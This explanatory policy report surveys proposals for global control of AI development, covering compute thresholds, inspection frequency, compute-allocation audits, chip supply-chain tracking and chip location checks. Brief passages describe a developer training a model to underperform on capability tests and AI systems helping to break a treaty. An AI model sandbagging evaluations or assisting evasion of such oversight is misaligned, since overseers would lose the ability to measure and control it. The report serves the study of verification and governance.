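# Continuous and comprehensive global control over AI development: what such a regime would require

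## What continuous and comprehensive control would mean

Continuous and comprehensive global control over AI development would let states limit or halt work on advanced AI everywhere, for as long as they judged necessary. No such arrangement exists. The fullest draft of one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. This proposal, the MIRI agreement for short, could stay in force for decades. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is shorter and narrower. According to the summary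 in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040.

In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wanted an outright ban without waiting for another warning shot.

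### What goes into an AI system

Better AI comes from more computing power (compute), better methods for learning (algorithms) and better material to learn from (data). *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 extinction-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, splits compute into better chips and the use of more chips for longer. The split is useful because a limit on the number of chips doesn't stop chips from getting faster.

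Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting the numbers (the "weights") that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. The MIRI agreement counts any process that optimises the weights as training, so its rules cover reworking an old model as well as building a new one. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working in close communication for weeks or months, while running one copy of the finished model takes far less hardware.

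An inspector could not tell from a count of a company's chips whether it was developing stronger models or only serving customers, because the same chips do both. In Gan's model of an AI company, serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety all compete for one pool of chips. A company going at full speed puts half of the pool into stronger models and 5% into safety, while another company with an identical building might only be serving customers.

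Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is given in FLOP per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Chip speed is commonly compared with that of the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the performance of one H100, which the MIRI agreement sets at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the chip's peak speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the calculations below assume 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, about 40% of peak.

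Nearly every proposal for control starts from compute, for reasons that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists. Large concentrations of chips are detectable, one party can keep chips from another, and inspectors can count them. Chips cannot be copied the way algorithms and datasets can, and few companies make the best ones. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, and these properties give inspectors something physical to check.

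### Why one country or one input leaves a gap

The argument for control is mostly about preventing catastrophe. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they hold that no one knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Company leaders who share this worry keep building because they reason that someone else would build it anyway. A halt would also allow more time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and military instability, so a state could want one without believing that AI threatens extinction. The UN board argues more modestly that rivals who can check each other's claims have less cause for an arms race. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and open some routes to authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse.

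A ban in one country would hold back AI development only until developers elsewhere caught up. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill, unveiled by American lawmakers in September 2026, that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up within six months of an American pause. Gan assumes that a follower starting six months behind would need 12 months, because followers learn from the leader and have less to learn as the gap closes. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project as an input, and it is not a measurement, but nobody in this debate gives a figure in decades. Scher and colleagues guess that a pact between the United States and China that left other countries unrestricted would last longer, perhaps a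 couple of years.

Nor does a national rule reliably bind the nation's own developers. The UN board notes that they can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

A rule on only one input fails in a similar way. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that a cap on training compute does not pause AI, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could after two years build what once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Freezing algorithms while leaving hardware unrestricted does no better, because the compute used in leading training runs has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, or sixteenfold every two years. Data rarely gets its own rule.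 The MIRI agreement covers it by including data curation and generation among the methods its research rules may restrict.

### Comprehensive and global

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines control as "comprehensive" if it covers capacity wherever there is enough of it to violate the agreement. This depends on the absolute amount of hardware left uncontrolled, not its share of the total. The paper cites a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A regime that covered 99.5% of them would still leave about 100,000 unwatched, enough for a very large training run.

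Computing capacity can also be spread across several buildings and owners. The MIRI agreement treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, if fast connections link them, or if they work together on a task. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking training runs, considers several owners who each lend a few chips to a shared project. An inspector who audits only one of them would see almost none of the project. Shavit proposes monitoring all owners in the background as if they were one owner with the world's whole stock of chips, which requires many more inspections.

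Comprehensive control does not have to reach every computer. The MIRI agreement allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed here, such a cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the agreement bans training. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. In either case, an owner could eventually exceed the limit without being monitored. The exemption is safe only if training this slow produces nothing dangerous, which becomes less likely if better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system.

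"Global" means that no jurisdiction is left out. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, distinguishes coordination among a subset of states, such as the United States and its allies, from comprehensive global coordination, which may look less achievable politically. A state can be covered without having signed. Under the MIRI agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and a country with no chips has little to inspect. In the case to worry about, which Finke sketches, the NATO states and China have signed, but a state outside the agreement gets enough chips for one training run at the permitted limit, which puts it on roughly equal footing with the leaders. How global a regime is therefore depends less on who has signed than on whether anyone can assemble or rent enough chips in a place where inspectors are not allowed.

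### Continuous

The last word is the one with arithmetic in it. Checks are continuous, in the sense that matters here, if they come more often than the time a violation needs. That time is easy to calculate:

time = size of the forbidden run ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

For 100,000 H100s, the denominator is 10^5 × 4 × 10^14, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 25,000 seconds, just under seven hours. The table also covers a looser limit of 10^26 FLOP and some smaller sites.

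| H100s in use | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |

An annual visit to the largest site could not enforce either limit. Monthly visits could not enforce the lower one, since the operator could complete a hundred such runs between two inspections. They would be barely adequate for the higher limit, because a run that started when the inspectors left would finish only about a day before they returned. The calculation somewhat underestimates the time a violator would need, because it incorrectly assumes that work divides perfectly among 100,000 chips and leaves out failed attempts and preparation. A real operator might need several times seven hours, but monthly visits would still be too infrequent to enforce the lower limit.

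Inspectors might not need to be present during a training run if they could read trustworthy records of it later. In Shavit's design, chips keep occasional snapshots of what they were computing, and inspectors examine a sample of chips. The worked examples aim for a 90% chance of discovering a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. This may be quite a good deterrent, because few states would train an illegal model knowing that exposure would probably follow within the month, but it comes too late for prevention. Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to sample chips on a rolling basis and aim to detect runs that had reached only a fraction of the limit.

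Prevention also requires somebody to recognise the violation after the alarm, decide what to do and stop it, all within the same seven hours. The MIRI agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of a major airport. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a team that set out when the run began and took the full 12 hours would arrive after it was over. This may be why the agreement does not rely on visits, but calls for "continuous on-site verification" of chip use and forbids any training run above 10^22 FLOP until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have approved it in writing. Instruments can do some of the monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows in simulations that two power readings a second are usually enough to distinguish training from inference.

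How often checks are needed depends on what a violator still has to do. A state with no suitable data centre must first build one. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far at around 4 months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build at 12 months, so a search for new sites every few weeks would leave time to react. The MIRI agreement has members update their chip registers at least every 90 days. About 320 H100s, diverted the day after an update, could perform 10^24 FLOP before the next one, so the register would not be enough by itself. The agreement also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and monitoring at the facilities.

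The speed of detection affects how states behave before anyone cheats. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that slow or unreliable checks deter less, tempt states to defect first for fear that others will, and leave less chance of stopping a defector. Gan adds that the time available to respond can shrink even while everyone complies, because if both sides keep buying chips during a pause, a secret project can cover the same ground faster. The leader's time to respond depends on how long the follower would need to catch up. In Gan's example, that falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years in. These figures rest on assumptions, including a doubling of compute every six months, but the direction does not depend on them much. A schedule of checks that is fast enough when an agreement is signed may therefore become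 too slow.

### Three tasks, and what they leave open

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the practical work into three tasks, depending on where a chip is. The first is to keep every monitored facility from breaking the rules. The second is to bring new chips under monitoring before anyone can use them elsewhere. The third is to find existing chips that are outside the regime.

The tasks depend on each other. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for hidden chips is a single large effort at the start. If new chips leak, the search has to continue indefinitely. And if the search fails, even perfect monitoring of known sites covers only what their owners chose to declare. Baker recounts how a nuclear inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

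Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for unknown facilities to fail first as the amount of compute that matters falls. The other two tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a known facility is doing, they can cut its power, and if they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. The search has no such fallback, because inspectors cannot cut power to a facility they have not found. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight published proposals they compared give more attention to monitoring known facilities than to either of the other tasks. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer chips, law and sovereignty, and how states would respond to a violation.

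Even if the regime succeeded completely at all three, research would remain unrestricted. A team with a modest number of permitted chips could find a method that needs a tenth of the compute, which would make every limit in the regime ten times too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. They also worry about approaches outside the current paradigm that might need few chips. The MIRI agreement therefore restricts some research directly, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea.

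Trained models are the other gap. Developers have released the weights of many capable models for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop people from using those. They aim only to prevent further large-scale training. Even when models remain in monitored data centres, it is difficult to know what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that AI systems could help to break the agreement, for instance by researching ways to spread training across chips with slow connections. This research would be inference, which the rules on training would allow. Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They treated the second problem as minor because the models of August 2025 did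 not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence themselves. Newer models are considerably stronger, and Scher and colleagues warned that each delay would make inference harder to monitor, and that monitoring it might become impossible.

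## The limits a regime would have to enforce

How much a regime has to monitor depends on the rule it enforces. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP requires monitoring only sites with tens of thousands of chips, because smaller sites would need many years to complete such a run. A ban at 10^24 FLOP requires monitoring far smaller sites too. If the rule instead limits the share of compute that a company may spend on research, auditors must account for every chip the company uses.

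The milder rules are usually called "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI development without necessarily stopping it. The mildest version prohibits nothing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

### Published compute accounts

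Under this rule, a company publishes how it divides its compute and lets an outsider check the figures. The AI Futures Project calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how they would work.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips and measures its size in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, and the person or account behind the job. For a research job, the company also stores the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the results feed into training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

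Next, the company converts its chip counts into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which helps make AI stronger, and everything else. An experiment that serves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. They think this is tolerable as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work in the other category.

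The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. Its report would include an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real liability, for example by making the accounts part of a company's financial disclosures.

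Finally, a third-party auditor checks the report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see does what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips depends on both checks. For instance, a requirement to get approval before a training run has no effect on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

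Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, but the procedure is still only a proposal. Two of the evasions that worry them most do not require deliberate lying. Staff under pressure to meet a target may gradually classify more capabilities work as something else, or have it done on another firm's computers.

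### A cap on research compute

The same accounts can support a limit. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate how a company might shift its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

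Counting customer traffic that feeds back into training, the capabilities total is 66% before the shift and 20% after it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI, by a year. They call this delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

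An auditing error that would be harmless in a voluntary report could matter a good deal under an enforced cap. If the 6% error is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

The effect of a cap also depends on how far research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Going from 66% to 15% would leave a company with 23% of its former research compute. In this model, its software progress would slow to about half its former rate if labour stayed the same. The real fall would probably be larger, because the AI agents that do some of the labour run on the same chips. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research acceleration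 to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% after accounting for growth in research compute, and concludes that this favours limits on research compute.

Lifland gives another reason to limit research as well as training runs. If developers have to delay training runs but can keep improving their software, the unused improvements accumulate. These could then produce a sudden burst of progress when a run is approved, or other countries could steal them in the meantime.

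An earlier set of options, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is meant to avoid the problem of classification. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Auditors would check that a company had published the code and results of its safety research, without having to judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would therefore pay for the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

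The compute for safety research may not have to come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that could take it from customers instead. In the baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best tested policy that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every level of capability, so the result does not carry over to an indefinite halt.

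### A rising ceiling on capability

Plan A limits what AI can do. That limit rises until the pause in 2035, and again from 2040. Inspectors would have to test every strong model, including those that developers keep for internal use.

The AI Futures Project suggests using a single score for this, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers cannot prepare for. A developer might deliberately train its model to do badly. The project expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deception.

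However, a model can only be scored once it exists. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. A developer could therefore exceed a capability limit by accident and find out only after training.

A related rule would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set delay, such as nine months from the end of its training. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about equal to such a lag or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately while the lag has more effect in the long run.

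The AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk if governments could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow each company a 1% risk per month. If three companies stayed at that limit, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It also warns that a government could misuse such a rule more easily than a compute cap, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

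The think tank IFP would restrict nothing until a danger appeared. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move compute and staff elsewhere, for instance into new applications, only if it crossed a threshold. IFP favours waiting because a slowdown also does harm, such as delaying cures for diseases. But regulators must recognise in time that a threshold has been crossed, so the regime needs much of the monitoring from the beginning.

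### Licences and bans

The stricter proposals set numerical thresholds for training itself. Some laws already do this in a mild form, without making developers ask for permission. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Aguirre, both ban training above 10^27 FLOP, require a licence from 10^25, and limit hardware speed. *A Narrow Path* also requires a licence, with no FLOP threshold, for any modification that makes a model more capable. *Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, bans training above 10^25 FLOP and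 relies heavily on hardware controls, with limits on chip production and firmware that stops a chip from working without a valid licence. The MIRI agreement sets the lowest thresholds and is the only one of the eight that would gather chips into monitored facilities.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware banned above | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
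| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

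The conversions into H100s use the chip's peak speed. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the same training limits, but the second permits ten times as much hardware in one installation. Running at 40% of peak speed, the largest installation allowed under *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would stop a developer long before the training limit did. The largest one allowed under *Keep the Future Human* would need nine and a half months.

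The hardware column also gives an idea of the inspectors' workload. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a power capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these sites may contain no AI chips, but a regulator can't know that without checking in some way. The MIRI limit of 16 chips would also cover sites too small to be counted in either estimate.

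Scher and colleagues would ban training above a limit set slightly below the compute used for capable models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. They want a margin for better algorithms, and they think that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Arms control has precedents for a cap below what states already possess, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

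The MIRI agreement works like a strict licensing system for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, estimate the total FLOP and use only approved techniques. The regime can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, so much ordinary AI work could continue.

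A stricter halt is simpler to define. The AI Futures Project's first option for the United States would make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. It might work as a stopgap, though companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and researchers would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project thinks that a halt between countries that had made no preparations might require each side to shut down most of its chips.

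### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI agreement's exemption for small clusters shows how a limit on hardware and a limit on training work together. Sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second. At that speed, they need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which training requires approval. On Scher and colleagues' more optimistic assumptions, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

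An owner with an unmonitored site could therefore complete, in under three weeks, a run that legally requires approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The ban on further training of existing models has a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and looks easier to evade. The same 16 chips would reach that threshold in about six months, or 73 days on the more optimistic assumptions. Someone who downloaded a strong model could therefore break the rule within a year without owning enough hardware to be monitored.

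The definition of a cluster is meant to stop people from evading the limit by using several small clusters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists operations per second, memory and how devices are connected as measurable properties of compute, and the MIRI definition uses all three. For chips on separate sites, a link counts as fast if it carries more than 25 gigabits per second. A cluster is also monitored if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, a condition meant to hinder training spread over many small sites. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit.

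A limit of sixteen H100s would affect few private individuals, since that many cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight. This would double the time a cluster at the limit needs, to 36 days for 10^22 FLOP and ten years for 10^24, but inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

### What a FLOP limit misses

FLOP is convenient to regulate because a developer can estimate a run's total before it begins, and an inspector can calculate the maximum from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The MIRI agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, because low-precision arithmetic is faster and might otherwise make a run look smaller.

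It is unclear how well the total tracks danger. Scher and colleagues state that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and call their own numbers guesses. The threshold for their ban differs from the one in *A Narrow Path* by a factor of a thousand. As algorithms improve, developers can also train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. A limit on large runs does little about small models, whose safety problems are the subject of *Small models, big threats* (2026).

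Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses several ways to do so. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further. Distillation uses one model to teach another, which can then learn with less compute than it would need from scratch. Model expansion enlarges a trained model instead of building a new one. Developers can also spend more compute on inference, so that the model works longer on each question.

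The MIRI agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning, but neither its definitions nor its article on training states whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could improve a model through a series of runs just below 10^22 FLOP without having to report any of them. Distillation raises a similar question, because the compute a teaching model uses to produce answers changes no weights and so may not count as training.

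Inference is the largest omission. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, more than three times the MIRI limit for a training run, but the limit does not cover this computation if the model's weights stay the same. Scher and colleagues saw OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, as an early sign that training might matter less in future.

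Dean and Larsen's accounts cover part of this gap, since they count a company's internal inference as capabilities compute when it serves capabilities research. This makes auditing harder. To enforce a training limit, an auditor needs to know how large a computation was and whether it changed a model's weights. Enforcing a cap on research also requires knowing what the computation was for.

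## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only for chips they know about. The regime can track each new chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many buildings, and a covert building may be hard to detect, whereas very few companies can make the chips.

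### From lithography machine to server rack

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them by printing the designs onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing, so ASML could give inspectors a list of every machine and its location.

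TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors at those plants could count the wafers going in and the finished processors coming out. But some processors on every wafer don't work, and a manufacturer that exaggerated its failure rate could leave working processors unrecorded, so inspectors would have to examine the rejects as well.

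Next, the processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. With so few suppliers, inspectors could count the stacks and compare that total with the first count. An H100 uses five working stacks. If a plant received a million stacks and reported 180,000 finished H100s, its operator would have to account for the other 100,000 stacks.

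Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, and no alternative to its CoWoS technique operates at a comparable scale. After packaging, an inspector can recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, and enter its serial number in a register. Server manufacturers then build the chips into machines, distributors sell the machines, and buyers install them. These last steps involve many more firms than the earlier ones. Inspectors would depend on sealed shipments, delivery records and a count on arrival.

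Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring factories in the 1987 INF treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases x-ray it. A chip is far easier to smuggle past a gate than a missile, and it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. Scher and colleagues therefore want monitoring at every stage from fabrication to assembly.

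Much of that monitoring would take place in Taiwan, whose disputed status makes it an awkward party to any treaty that China signs. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

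### Registers, resales and factories

The MIRI agreement gives each member 120 days to register all its clusters above the 16-chip limit. The entries include the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The agreement's technical body must approve every later transfer, and inspectors may observe it. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Without this rule, an owner could report a thousand chips as broken and send them to a hidden site.

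The agreement requires members only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and notice when somebody is assembling a large cluster. Its drafters considered a register of every chip sold but decided against it, because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once members have listed the clusters. A patient buyer who placed many small orders through different companies could prove that expectation wrong.

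Plan A has stricter rules for buyers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need further permission to resell chips. The essay compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and pharmacies to record each sale. It guesses that chip-making would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and that chip prices would rise by perhaps a few per cent.

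The comparison is useful for judging the burden on industry. It gives less reason to expect that chip tracking would work, because a drug regulator can tolerate some leakage, whereas a few hundred missing H100s could be enough for a forbidden training run.

The MIRI agreement controls chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. A member that wants to buy AI chips from another member can normally expect approval. To buy the machines that make them, it needs the consent of the Executive Council, on which the United States and China each have a veto. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many. They worry that a country could join, build up its own supply chain, and then withdraw. For the same reason, the Council may cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year.

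If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can. This gives the owner a strong reason to cooperate, because each week of obstruction means a week of lost sales. If tracking failed everywhere, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they were making only other kinds of chip, and the world would lose whatever useful work the new chips might have done. A ban would also not affect chips that manufacturers had already sold.

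### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Cameras and head counts require access to the building. A chip can also prove roughly where it is by answering a timed signal, often called a ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper bound on the distance:

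distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Singapore, and a server in the city gets a valid answer from one of them after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,500 km away, or 1,000 km if the signal travelled through fibre. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer. A cautious inspector would assume the higher speed, because a smuggler might use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

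The owner of a chip can delay its response to a server but cannot speed it up. A fast response proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might mean only that the network was busy. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so the servers have to be close to the declared site. Using several servers in different directions narrows the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. A chip in a warehouse doesn't respond, so the regime needs a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before inspectors look for it.

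Anyone who extracted the secret key from a chip smuggled to China could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer on time while the real chip worked elsewhere. Forwarding the signal from Singapore to the chip would not work, because the detour would add a detectable delay. MIRI's *Summary* of the research warns that manufacturers did not design the security of current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

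Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that would hold up against a competent state trying to break them in secret. Weaker versions could be ready in months. Smugglers have fewer resources than states, so location checks may become good enough for export control well before they are good enough for a treaty between the United States and China. Until then, a treaty would need inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology. Location checks would be less intrusive, since they need only reveal the general area where a chip is working. But they can't show who is using the chip, so they wouldn't detect a customer in Beijing renting one in Singapore.

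### American export rules

No authority tracks AI chips worldwide. American export controls come closest, though they are meant to preserve the US lead over China, not to limit AI development. The current rule for many chips is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect on 15 January. Before that, the Bureau normally refused licences to sell such chips to China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The limit is about 1.3 H100-equivalents per chip by the usual measure of processing performance. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the rule implements a policy President Trump announced in December 2025, under which the US government would take a 25% fee on the sales.

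An applicant has to supply much of the information that a global register would need:

- a description of how the Chinese buyer checks its own customers, so that military users and other prohibited parties cannot gain remote access
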